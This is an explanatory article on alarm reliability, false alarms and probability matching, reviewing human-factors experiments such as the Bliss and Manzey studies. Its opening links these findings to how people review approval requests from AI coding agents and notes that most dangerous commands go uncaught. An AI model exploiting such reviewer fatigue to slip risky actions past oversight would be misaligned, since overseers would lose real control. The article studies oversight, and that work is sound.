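# Alarm reliability and operator response: probability matching, the cry-wolf effect and approval requests from AI agents

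## What does an alarm experiment measure, and why are most alarms false?

An alarm system monitors a process and signals when its readings suggest danger. Smoke detectors, collision warnings in cars and the alarm panels of chemical plants all sometimes sound when nothing is wrong. People who have met many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms more slowly, or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy, and have measured it in the laboratory since the 1980s. It matters because a person who has stopped responding will miss true alarms too.

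The question now arises for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's computer, because many of them stop before a risky step and send an approval request, which asks the person to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of these requests. In an experiment described in the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), 1,053 paid testers reviewed commands and caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

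### The standard experiment

In the usual experiment, each participant works on a demanding main task while also dealing with an alarm that is sometimes wrong. Without the main task, participants could answer every alarm and lose almost nothing, whereas in a cockpit or a control room false alarms take time from other work. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), for example, 138 undergraduates worked on a mentally demanding hand-eye task while alarms came up that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

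A later version from the Technical University of Berlin, *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), put 56 students in charge of a simulated chemical plant. For the main task, each student had 15 seconds to read how much of a chemical the plant had and how much it needed, work out the difference, type it in and send the order. Meanwhile, about six containers a minute passed through a quality-control station. Each stayed there for five seconds under a green light (product in order) or a red one (product faulty), and the student could click a button to rework the container or do nothing and let it pass. Nothing else on the screen showed whether the light was right, though participants in three further experiments could check.

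The students' pay depended on both jobs. A correct order earned 1.5 points, a correct decision about a container earned two and a wrong one lost two, and the points could add up to €8 to a basic fee of €7. A missed fault therefore lost as many points as a needless repair, whereas with most real dangers the two errors are not equally serious. The students first went through 100 containers with a buzzer after every wrong decision. They then saw a table of the alarm's actual record, so they knew how often it erred before they began the measured part, which consisted of two blocks of 100 containers.

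Cockpit studies use the same design with different materials. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, asked 12 student pilots to use a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target. A small display in the corner of the screen showed nearby aircraft and gave an alert when one seemed likely to come within three miles. Here the pilots could check the traffic themselves, so they did not have to rely on the alert alone.

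Researchers record how often participants respond to the alarm, how long they take and how many of their decisions are correct. They also score the main task, since participants who spend less time on alarms may complete more orders or track more steadily. Participants can score well on one measure and badly on another. If nine in ten red lights are false, a student who clicks on every one has a response rate of 100%, but nine in ten of those clicks are mistakes. Response times can also be hard to interpret. Wickens and Colcombe expected that later answers might be more accurate, because a possible collision becomes easier to judge as time passes.

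### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Every event that an alarm system assesses has one of four outcomes. A dangerous event is a hit if it sets off the alarm and a miss if it does not. A harmless event is a false alarm if it sets off the alarm and a correct rejection if it does not. A detector's hit rate is the share of dangerous events that set off the alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do. The Berlin detector had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4.

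Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how any observer tells signals from noise, explains why the two proportions rise and fall together. Suppose that the detector takes one reading of each event, such as the molecular weight of a product. Dangerous events give higher readings on average, but the two ranges overlap. The alarm sounds when a reading passes a fixed value, the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous events and also more of the harmless ones. To gain on both counts an engineer needs a detector whose readings overlap less, and the measure of this is sensitivity, written d′. It is the distance between the average readings for dangerous and for harmless events, in standard deviations. If both sets of readings follow bell curves of equal width, then

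d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. For the Berlin detector this comes to 0.84 + 0.25, or 1.09. A d′ of zero would mean that the alarm sounds as often for harmless events as for dangerous ones.

Wickens and Colcombe's counts show the trade-off. In their first experiment, 46 of 80 aircraft were on course for a conflict, and the simple on-off alert missed 10 of these and gave 10 false alarms. For a second experiment they lowered the alert's threshold. Misses fell to 4 and false alarms rose to 16, leaving the total number of errors at 20.

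### From the detector to the operator

An operator seldom knows either of these rates. Experience teaches something else, namely how often an alarm that has sounded turns out to be true. This is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Its counterpart for silence is the negative predictive value, or NPV, the share of silent periods in which there really is no danger. To get it, one divides the correct rejections by the sum of correct rejections and misses. Both values depend on something outside the detector, the base rate, which is how often the dangerous event occurs among all events. With b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formula becomes

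PPV = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

If the Berlin detector checks 100 containers at a plant where 5 are faulty, the alarm goes off for 4 of the faulty ones (0.8 × 5) and 38 of the 95 good ones (0.4 × 95). Only 4 of the 42 alarms are true, a PPV of about 0.1. At a plant where 80 of the 100 are faulty, the alarm goes off for 64 of the faulty ones and 8 of the 20 good ones, so the PPV is 64/72, or about 0.9. Operators would think the same detector worthless at the first plant and excellent at the second.

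An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by H/F, which is 2 for this detector. Odds of 1 to 19 before the alarm become 2 to 19 after it, so danger is still unlikely.

Manzey and colleagues used this property in their experiment. All five groups worked with the same detector, and only the share of faulty containers differed. The table gives their PPV and NPV for each group. The remaining columns follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The last column shows overall reliability, the share of all events that the detector classifies correctly.

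| Base rate | True alarms per 100 events | False alarms per 100 events | PPV | NPV | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 38 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 61% |
| 18% | 14 | 33 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 64% |
| 33% | 26 | 27 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 67% |
| 54% | 43 | 18 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 71% |
| 81% | 65 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 76% |

The groups with a more reliable red light had a less reliable green light. They also had more alarms, over 70 per 100 containers at the top of the range compared with about 40 at the bottom. A difference between the groups therefore may not come from the PPV alone.

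In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, which means responding to an alarm as instructed when it sounds, from reliance, which means taking no action while it is silent. Meyer expected false alarms to weaken mainly compliance and misses to weaken mainly reliance, though some later experiments cast doubt on whether the effects are that separate.

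### Why rare dangers make most alarms false

Most dangers that people install alarms for are rare, so real systems tend to fall near or above the top row of the table. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes a hypothetical air-cargo scanner that checks 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. The scanner performs well, with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Even so, 500 of the 590 alarms that staff must check by opening items are false, which gives a PPV of 0.15.

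In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise argue that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn drivers of collisions that were never going to happen. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observe that a strict threshold does not solve the problem. If the Berlin detector's engineers raised its threshold until only 1% of sound containers set off the alarm, with d′ still at 1.09, the hit rate would drop to about 11%. At a base rate of 5%, more than 60% of the alarms would still be false.

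In practice, designers instead set the threshold low because they assume that missing a danger is far worse than raising a needless alarm. *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) calls this the fail-safe approach. By this reasoning, if a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. Many false alarms are then unavoidable, as *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) points out, and the PPV can become quite low.

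But the calculation depends on somebody acting on each alarm. Wickens and Colcombe warn that operators may begin to ignore a system with many false alarms, and then the low threshold no longer provides the protection that justified it. Some operators even switch the alarm off. Cazares describes how, on an American warship near Bahrain in 1987, someone had silenced the radar warning because its frequent beeps annoyed him. The operator was looking away when the screen flashed a warning about an Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

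Cazares proposes putting a second, more expensive scanner behind the first and sending it only the 590 suspect items. The second scanner gives a false alarm for 4% of the harmless items it receives, hardly better than the first scanner's 5%, but its PPV is 0.81. Most of the gain comes from the base rate, because 15% of the items that reach the second scanner contain explosives, against 1% of the original stream. If it scanned all 10,100 items by itself with the same hit and false-alarm rates, its PPV would be only about 0.2. The second scanner also misses two explosives that the first had flagged, which raises the total number of misses from 10 to 12.

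### Three meanings of "reliability", and a misleading rate

Papers in this field use the word "reliability" for different quantities. Bliss and colleagues mean the PPV, and Manzey and colleagues follow them. Wickens and Colcombe mean overall reliability, and call their alert 75% reliable because it classified 60 of 80 aircraft correctly. Its PPV was 0.78, which is close to 75% only because more than half of the aircraft were on course for a conflict. At a base rate of 1%, the same alert would still classify about 71% of aircraft correctly, but fewer than 3% of its alarms would be true. Onnasch and colleagues, who studied alarms that miss dangers, mean the hit rate, which is the share of critical events that the alarm correctly indicates.

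So figures from different papers may need conversion before they can be compared. Onnasch and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which covered 22 studies and found that people did worse with automated help than without it once the automation's reliability fell below about 70%. A reader who mistook this threshold for a PPV would reject almost every alarm designed to detect a rare danger. Cazares's first scanner classifies 95% of items correctly, well above 70%, but its PPV is 0.15. Overall reliability is also a poor guide when danger is rare, because a scanner that never sounded would classify about 99% of the same items correctly.

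The term "false-alarm rate" is also ambiguous. It usually means the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, but Cazares notes that some engineers use it for the number of false alarms per hour or per metre, because a sensor that sweeps a road for buried bombs meets no separate harmless events to count. Even the usual sense is easy to misread, because a false-alarm rate of 1% sounds as though one alarm in a hundred were false. Suppose a detector with that rate catches every danger, and there is one dangerous event for every 900 harmless ones. The harmless events set off nine alarms and the dangerous event sets off one, so 90% of the alarms are false.

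## Do people answer alarms as often as alarms are true?

An operator who has learned that 30% of an alarm's warnings are true might answer about 30% of them, which psychologists call probability matching. The operator might also answer nearly all of them or hardly any, which is called extreme responding. The first large experiment on the question, in Florida, found that about nine in ten people matched. Two decades later, average response rates in a Berlin experiment also looked like matching when the share of true warnings was lower, but most participants were extreme responders.

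The same average response rate can have different consequences in a control room. If every operator answers 30% of alarms, each true alarm has about a 30% chance of a response, whoever is on shift. If three operators in ten answer every alarm and the other seven answer none, the average is the same, but on most shifts the operator answers no alarms.

### The Florida experiment

In the doctoral dissertation *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, Bliss (1993) set out to establish that the cry-wolf effect was real and to measure its size. The dissertation was the first report of the experiment with 138 University of Central Florida students and alarms that were 25%, 50% or 75% true. The students alternated between two tasks from an automated battery of performance tests. The alarms had three degrees of urgency. The mildest was a green signal with a low-urgency sound from an airliner's cockpit,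 and the other two were yellow and red with more urgent sounds. Bliss recorded how often, how quickly and how accurately the students responded, scored their performance on the main task, and gave them a questionnaire afterwards.

About 90% of the students (roughly 124) answered only some of the alarms, at a rate close to the share that were true. The other 10% or so (roughly 14) answered all or none. Bliss and colleagues gave the same percentages when they published the work in 1995, and later researchers, including those in Berlin, cite that article as evidence of probability matching.

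Manzey and colleagues note that the Florida students tended to answer somewhat more alarms than were true. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also modestly affected response rates.

Probability matching does not help people identify the true alarms. A student who answers one alarm in four, and can't tell true from false, will on average answer one in four of the true ones. With a PPV of 25%, 25 of every 100 alarms are true, and the student would answer about six of those.

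### The Berlin experiment

Manzey and colleagues expected similar results in the first of their four experiments. They predicted that most students would match at PPVs from 0.3 to 0.7. At 0.1 and 0.9 they expected extreme responding, since someone who matches when only 10% of alarms are true already ignores about 90% of them.

The 56 students in the simulated chemical plant could not check the containers, so they had only the alarm's record to go by.

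Average response rates rose with the PPV, and the groups differed more in the second block of 100 containers than in the first. In the second block, the group with a PPV of 0.1 answered about 16% of its red lights. Rates stayed close to the PPV up to 0.5, then jumped to more than 90% in the groups at 0.7 and 0.9. Under the experiment's scoring, answering a red light gave a better average score than ignoring it only when the PPV was above 0.5, and the jump came just past that point.

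Ignoring alarms left more time for the main task, and the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less sent more chemical orders than the two groups with more reliable alarms. The students made the most correct decisions about the red lights at the highest and lowest PPVs, and the fewest at a PPV of 0.5, where answering and ignoring are each wrong half the time.

Wiczorek and Manzey had already described these averages in 2010, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* Their students were apparently the same as those in the 2014 paper, since the number, sexes and mean age all match. Wiczorek and Manzey interpreted the rates at the three lower PPVs as a kind of probability matching. The 2014 paper examined the students individually and reached a different conclusion.

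For this analysis, Manzey and colleagues used only the second block. They classed students as extreme responders if they answered at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%, and as mixed otherwise. By this rule, 35 of the 56 students were extreme responders. At PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9, 16 of the 21 students answered nearly every alarm, five were mixed, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. In the other three groups, at least half of the alarms were false. Of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored nearly every alarm, 16 were mixed, and three, one in each group, answered nearly every alarm.

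Even so, the PPV accounted for only about 54% of the variation in response rates between students. Much of the rest came from students responding differently to the same alarm.

### How extreme responders can produce an average that looks like matching

Suppose ten operators each answer every alarm whose PPV meets their own minimum and ignore the rest. The lowest minimum is 0.05, the next is 0.15, and so on in steps of 0.1 up to 0.95.

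If all ten operators get an alarm with a PPV of 0.3, three answer every time and seven never do, so the average response rate is 30%. With a PPV of 0.5, five operators answer and the average is 50%, and with a PPV of 0.7 it is 70%. A graph of the averages would show perfect probability matching, although no operator matched.

Many of the real students used a mixed strategy, but the students' combined response rates were still close to matching. Manzey and colleagues report the strategies for the three low groups together, but the split within each group can be worked out from the number of mixed students in each statistical test. The last column of the table assumes that students who ignored nearly all alarms answered none, and that those who answered nearly all alarms answered all of them.

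| PPV | Students | Ignored nearly all | Mixed | Answered nearly all | Average rate of the mixed students | Resulting group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

At a PPV of 0.3, the 11 students answered 30% of alarms on average, equal to the PPV. But five of them answered almost none, one answered almost all, and the other five answered nearly half on average. The match between the group average and the PPV is a coincidence of how many students responded in each way.

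To tell whether people match, a researcher therefore needs each person's response rate. When only group figures are available, the standard deviation of the individual rates can help. In a group that answers half of its alarms, it is close to zero if everyone answers about half, and 0.5 if half of the members answer every alarm and the rest answer none.

### Did the mixed students match?

The "mixed" category covers every response rate between 10% and 90%, so it is much looser than matching. In every group Manzey and colleagues tested, the mixed students' average response rate was higher than the PPV: 0.20 at a PPV of 0.1, 0.47 at 0.3, 0.66 at 0.5 and 0.84 at 0.7.

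They concluded that only the students at 0.3 were consistent with matching, because only their response rate did not differ significantly from the PPV. But that group had the largest difference, 0.17. It was not significant because there were only five students and their rates varied widely. The test result implies a standard deviation of about 0.24. Somebody who answered 30% of alarms at random would have answered about 14 of the 47 red lights in a block, give or take six, and the standard deviation across a group of such people would have been only about 0.07. At least some of the five must therefore have been a long way from 30%. The result at 0.1 is also less certain than the paper suggests, because with four students the difference just missed the usual 5% level.

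Overestimating the alarm's reliability could explain the mixed students' extra responses only at a PPV of 0.1. After the training block, Wiczorek and Manzey asked the students how many of the alarm's signals had been right and wrong. Students with a PPV of 0.1 overestimated it, those with 0.3 or 0.5 were about right, and those with 0.7 underestimated it. The students also saw a table of the true figures before the measured blocks began, which makes this explanation less likely even at 0.1.

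Response rates rose with the students' estimates of the PPV (a correlation of 0.65) and less strongly with their stated trust in the alarm (0.35). Once Wiczorek and Manzey accounted for the estimates, trust did not explain how the PPV affected behaviour. Students trusted the alarm least at a PPV of 0.5, where they could predict it least, yet they answered it more often there than at 0.1 or 0.3.

Manzey and colleagues suggest that the mixed students were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether, so they compromised by taking some notice of the red lights while leaving time for the main task. This is a guess, because the experimenters did not ask the students for their reasons. It would explain why the response rates were above the PPV, which matching alone does not.

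The students' responses to green lights are another reason to doubt that they were simply matching probabilities. In the group whose alarm had an NPV of 0.86, about 14% of green lights were wrong. A student who matched would have reworked that share of the green-lit containers, but all 12 students let at least 90% of them pass. At an NPV of 0.72, matching would have meant reworking 28%, but students reworked fewer than 10% on average. Students often overrode green lights only in the last group, where most green lights were wrong, and two of the ten did so nearly every time. Students thus seem to have overridden green lights much less readily than red ones.

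The high response rates at PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9 may also overstate how often people would respond in a real plant. Answering a red light took only a few clicks, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made people more willing to answer. In a real plant, a response usually involves much more work.

### Why the two laboratories disagree

About 10% of participants were extreme responders in Florida, compared with 62% in Berlin. Part of this gap comes from the choice of PPVs. A Berlin student with a PPV of 0.1 saw about 42 red lights in a block, four of them true. A perfect matcher would have answered four and ignored 38, or just over 90%, so the rule would have counted that student as an extreme responder. Much the same happens at a PPV of 0.9. The Florida experiment had no PPVs so close to 0 or 1.

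The fairer comparison is with the Berlin groups at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, where the two strategies produce different responses. About half of those 34 students were extreme responders, compared with a tenth in Florida. That gap is still too large to be due to chance. With samples of this size, sampling error would put the Berlin share between a third and two thirds, and the Florida share between about 6% and 16%.

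The cut-off may explain some of the remaining difference. Bliss and colleagues describe their extreme responders as using an all-or-none strategy. If they applied this strictly, a student who answered 95% of the alarms would have counted as a matcher in Florida and as an extreme responder in Berlin. People busy with another task will sometimes fail to answer an alarm they meant to answer, so a strict rule would miss many who were trying to answer everything.

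A more important difference may be whether people could check if an alarm was true. Bliss's 2003 review of extreme responding covered experiments from the same line of research, with PPVs from 0.50 to 0.75. According to Manzey and colleagues, the review found that 0% to 12% of participants were extreme responders when they could check the alarm against other information, and up to 52% were when they could not.

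About half of the students in the Berlin groups with PPVs of 0.5 and 0.7 were also extreme responders, which is within the same range. The two laboratories therefore got similar results for alarms that nobody can check. The exception is the 10% from the original Florida experiment, which resembles the results for alarms that people could check. The students in that experiment may have had some means of judging the alarms, but the resemblance alone does not establish this. The review also covered no PPVs below 0.50, so it has no bearing on the low PPVs at which the Berlin students gave up on their alarms.

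*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) shows intermediate responding when people can check the alarms. Thirty students carried out flight-like tasks on one screen while a second screen gave warnings about two engines. A half-hour session with an ordinary on-off alarm had 100 warnings, 18 of them true. To answer one, a student pressed a key to bring up the oil temperature and pressure, then decided whether the engine needed correcting.

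If these students had matched, they would have answered 18% of the warnings, but they answered 54%. The standard deviation was 0.26, about half of what it would have been if every student had answered all or none, so many must have answered some warnings and ignored others. This agrees with the review's finding that extreme responding is uncommon when people can check. It also shows that people can answer only some alarms without matching.

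The scoring helps to explain the high rate. Students lost three points for ignoring a true warning but only one for investigating a false one, and they got that point back if they then correctly left the engine alone. A student who investigated every warning and made no mistakes would have averaged about 0.54 points per warning, against 0.28 for ignoring them all, not counting time lost from the other tasks. The Berlin scoring treated the two errors alike, and at a low PPV it rewarded students for ignoring the alarm, whereas this scoring rewarded them for investigating.

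In the 1993 Florida study, the alarms varied in urgency and the main task varied in difficulty, whereas in Berlin both stayed the same. This variation could make all-or-none responding look like probability matching. If the three alarm colours were equally common, a student who answered every red alarm and ignored every green and yellow one would have an overall response rate of 33%, close to what matching would produce at a PPV of 25%. A student who answered every alarm during the easier main task and none during the harder one could also appear to be matching. Few students can have been so strict, since urgency and task difficulty affected response rates only modestly, but milder versions of these habits would also have moved overall response rates away from 0% and 100%.

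The effects of training, feedback and knowledge of the PPV are harder to assess, because the laboratories did not vary them one at a time. Telling people the PPV cannot be enough to make them extreme responders, since Bustamante and Bliss also told their students, and updated the score after every alarm. The Berlin students prepared for longer, and at the end of their preparation they saw the table of the alarm's actual record. During the measured blocks they got no feedback on individual decisions, but they saw their overall results after each block.

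Research on simpler choices suggests why such preparation might matter. In the experiments in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, people chose with money at stake, and matching persisted even when the outcomes had no pattern to exploit. Many of those who matched still rated always choosing the likelier outcome as the better strategy once they had read a description of it. They also scored lower than the non-matchers on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The paper concludes that matching is an intuitive response that people can override by thinking about the alternatives, but often do not.

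The Berlin students had more reason and opportunity than most to think about them. They had a table of the alarm's errors, a bonus that depended on their decisions, and a first block in which to try out a way of working. Their response rates moved further apart in the second block, after they had gained practice, which fits this explanation. Operators who spend months with the same alarm get far more practice, but they seldom see a table of its errors.

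## Is it a mistake to answer only some alarms?

Answering only some alarms is usually a mistake for an operator who cannot check them. The alarms look alike, so any reason to answer one applies equally to the next. On average, the best policy is to answer all of them or none. Which is better depends on the PPV and on how serious each kind of error is.

### The cost rule

Let C be the cost of a needless response and M the cost of a missed danger. An operator who answers an alarm loses C if it is false, which has a probability of 1 − PPV. An operator who ignores it loses M if it is true, which has a probability of PPV. Answering is cheaper on average when

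PPV × M > (1 − PPV) × C

which is the same as

PPV > C / (C + M)

The Berlin researchers take this approach to the decision from Meyer. If a miss and a needless response are equally bad, as they were in the simulated chemical plant, an operator should answer when the PPV is above 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05.

Put another way, an operator should answer an alarm if one miss would do more harm than responding needlessly to all the false alarms that come with each true one. Cazares's first scanner gave 500 false alarms and 90 true ones, or between five and six false alarms for each true one. Missing a bomb is plainly more than about six times as bad as opening a harmless parcel, so staff should open the suspect items.

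Answering also takes time from other work, whether the alarm is true or false. If the lost work is worth T, the threshold rises to (C + T) / (C + M). In Berlin, C and M were both four points, the difference between winning two and losing two. Students with the three least reliable alarms sent about 75 orders in a 13-minute block, earning about 0.14 points a second. A repair that took three seconds of clicking would lose them about 0.4 points and raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55. Ignoring the lights would then be the better choice at a PPV of exactly 0.5. The effect can be larger with real dangers. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless response, and the lost work adds as much harm again as the needless response, the threshold roughly doubles to 0.10.

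Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, apply similar reasoning to forecasts whose users heed only a share q of the warnings. In their model, protecting oneself costs the same whether or not the danger comes. If that cost is T, the loss without protection is M and the chance of the danger is p, the average cost of a warning is

qT + (1 − q)pM

This cost changes linearly as q rises from 0 to 1, so its lowest value is at one end. Answering some but not all warnings can match the best policy only when answering all of them and answering none have the same cost. This holds as long as every warning has the same chance of being true and every response has the same cost.

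### What matching costs

If p is the PPV, a person who matches is right on a share p² + (1 − p)² of alarms. The first term is the share of alarms that are true and answered, and the second is the share that are false and ignored. At a PPV of 0.25, matching is right 62.5% of the time, while ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time. The table compares the policies over 100 such alarms, 25 of them true, and measures losses in units of one needless response.

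| Policy | True alarms answered | False alarms answered | Correct decisions | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 0 | 75% | 25 | 500 |
| Match | 6.25 | 18.75 | 62.5% | 37.5 | 394 |
| Answer every alarm | 25 | 75 | 25% | 75 | 75 |

Probability matching never produces the smallest total loss. If missing a real danger is as bad as answering a false alarm, matching wastes effort on false alarms. If misses are worse, the loss from matching is more than five times the loss from answering every alarm, because three quarters of the real dangers get no response.

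Matching loses the most accuracy at PPVs of 0.25 and 0.75, where it is correct 12.5 percentage points less often than the better of the other two policies. Bliss and colleagues used both values. At 0.5 matching loses no accuracy, since every policy is right half the time.

The Berlin students with a mixed strategy did worse than true matchers would have. At a PPV of 0.3, they answered 47% of the red lights on average, which would make about 51% of their decisions correct. Matching would have made 58% correct, and ignoring every light would have made 70% correct. However, the students did rework nearly half of the faulty containers the alarm had found.

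### A good score can be unsafe

At the Berlin plant with a base rate of 5%, a student who never reworked a container would have made the right decision about 95 containers in 100. One who obeyed both lights would have been right about only 61. But the first student would have let all five faulty containers through, while the second would have missed only one. If every wrong decision counts the same, the first student scores better, even though never reworking a container makes the alarm useless.

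Manzey and colleagues accept that ignoring alarms can be rational in such conditions, "albeit not with respect to safety". They add that the argument fails if misses have dramatically worse consequences than false alarms.

In a workplace, missed alarms and needless responses may also affect the operator differently from the people the alarm protects. The operator gives up time for every response, while the harm from a missed gas leak may fall mostly on the neighbours. Suppose that a miss is twice as bad as a needless response for the operator, but 20 times as bad for everyone together. The threshold for responding is then 0.33 for the operator and 0.05 for everyone together. If the alarm's PPV is between the two, the operator has good reason to ignore an alarm that everyone else has good reason to want answered.

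Experience may not correct this. If an operator ignores 20 alarms in a row, each with a 5% chance of being true, there is a 36% chance that all 20 are false. In that case, the operator learns only that ignoring the alarm saves time.

### Why people match

Psychologists knew about probability matching long before anyone applied the idea to alarms. Brunswik first documented it in rats in 1939, and two other research teams reported it in people in 1951 (Ellerby and Tunney, 2017, *The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice*). In the usual human experiment, participants repeatedly predict which of two lights will come on. If one light comes on 70% of the time at random, the best policy is to predict it every time, which psychologists call maximising. Many people instead match the probability, predicting that light about 70% of the time. An operator who cannot check an alarm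 faces much the same choice, since answering it amounts to predicting that the alarm is true.

One popular explanation is that people do not believe the lights are random, so they vary their predictions in the hope of working out the sequence. Ellerby and Tunney gave 120 people 420 predictions to make, paid them two pence for each correct one, and told half of them that there was no pattern. Telling them this had no detectable effect on their choices, but it did not change their beliefs about patterns either, so by itself it was a weak test of the explanation. In a second experiment, the researchers hid the individual outcomes, which left no visible sequence to search, and people still chose in much the same way. Participants who believed in a pattern also did not maximise less than the others, once the analysis accounted for how much they had relied on strategy.

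Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 young adults. They estimated that 85% of the participants searched for patterns, but that this reduced performance by only 6%. They estimated larger reductions from exploration, which means trying the less rewarding option to learn about it (19%), and recency, which means giving too much weight to the latest outcomes (13%). Recency at its most extreme means always predicting whichever light came on last, which produces perfect matching. If one light comes on 70% of the time, a person using this rule will predict it 70% of the time.

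Pattern search, exploration and recency all depend on seeing outcomes. During the measured blocks, the Berlin students did not learn which red lights had been true, and Manzey and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that students were following patterns. The three habits therefore cannot easily explain the mixed responses there, although habits from the training block might have persisted. They could matter more in a real control room, where an operator usually finds out whether an alarm was true by answering it but may not after ignoring it. If the PPV might change, answering a few alarms is a way to check.

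Ellerby and Tunney's results instead support the view that matching is an intuition that people can override. Participants who knew the odds from the start chose the likelier light 85% of the time in their first ten predictions. Those who had to learn the odds reached only 79% in their last ten, after more than 400 predictions. In all six groups, participants who reported relying more on strategy also chose the likelier light more often. Each step on a five-point scale from pure intuition to pure strategy was associated with an increase of about seven percentage points. This finding is less convincing because participants filled in the scale afterwards, and anyone who had noticed the best policy would naturally call it a strategy. The effect of knowing the odds fits the extreme responding in Berlin.

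Ellerby and Tunney (2019), in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, suggest that this poor policy comes to mind first because it suited the search for food. They imagine a forager who can visit one of two areas of forest each day. Seven edible items a day grow in one area and three in the other, and anything left uneaten stays there. If the forager visits the richer area on the first two days, that area will have seven items on the third day but the poorer one will have nine, so it is better to switch. If the forager can take at most ten items a day, the best sequence settles into seven visits to the richer area for every three to the poorer one, the same ratio in which the food grows.

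This does not happen with an alarm that checks separate events. In Berlin each container left after five seconds, and letting one pass did not make the next red light more likely to be true. People might still carry the habit over to tasks it does not suit, but we would then expect other primates to share it. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, gave people and Guinea baboons very similar tasks. People tended towards matching only when they had two options, and maximised more when they had three. The baboons usually maximised. When they could correct a wrong choice and still get the food, some of their choices became random or favoured one side of the screen, but they did not match. Ellerby and Tunney accept that an animal can learn to overrule an instinct, so these results do not rule out a shared instinct.

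Weak incentives may also contribute to matching. It cost a participant in the two-light experiment only about £1 over the whole session, and Ellerby and Tunney cite several earlier studies in which higher rewards reduced the number of people who matched. In Berlin the incentive was not trivial, since at a PPV of 0.3 a student who matched would have scored about 23 points less on the red lights in a block than one who ignored them all, while chemical orders brought in about 112 points. Response rates there also became more extreme in the second block, even though students got no feedback on individual decisions.

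All of these explanations treat a warning like any other signal. They predict that people will answer too many alarms when the PPV is low and too few when it is high, by similar amounts. The Berlin results did not show this symmetry. At a PPV of 0.9, all ten students answered nearly every red light, which was the best policy. At 0.1, the best policy was to ignore the lights, and the odds were just as clear, but only seven of the 12 students did so. The groups are small, but a reluctance to ignore warnings would produce this difference. When students in a later experiment could check the containers, those with a PPV of 0.1 rarely ignored a red light without checking, although both mistakes still counted equally in the scoring.

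However, reluctance alone doesn't explain why somebody would answer half of the alarms, because a student who minded misses enough should have answered every one. Manzey and colleagues' idea of a compromise with the main task would explain it, and the compromise may have been more sensible than it looks. Students had a pause of up to three seconds between chemical orders, and answering a red light during a pause took less time away from work than answering one during a calculation. A student who privately thought misses were worse than the scoring implied could have had good reason to answer lights during pauses and ignore those during calculations. If students did this, the answered lights should cluster in the pauses, which researchers could check in the recorded times.

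For alarms that nobody can check, then, quick intuition and reluctance to ignore a warning fit the evidence better than pattern search or foraging.

### Beliefs about the PPV

The cost rule uses the true PPV, but operators can act only on their estimate of it. The Berlin students' estimates predicted their response rates well but erred towards the middle of the range. Wiczorek and Manzey found that the students underestimated PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9 but overestimated one of 0.1. Part of this may be because an estimate cannot fall below zero or rise above one, so near either end there is more room for error towards the middle.

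With a threshold of 0.5, such errors do little harm. A student who mistakes a PPV of 0.1 for 0.2 should still ignore the alarm. When misses are very harmful and the threshold is about 0.05, the same kind of error may lead an operator to answer an alarm whose true PPV is only 0.03. This wastes some time, but it is safer than ignoring an alarm that should be answered.

### Does trust drive the response?

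Many theories of automation hold that an alarm's record affects operators' behaviour by changing how much they trust the alarm. On this view, false alarms reduce trust, so operators answer less often. Psychologists call trust a mediator if it links cause and effect in this way.

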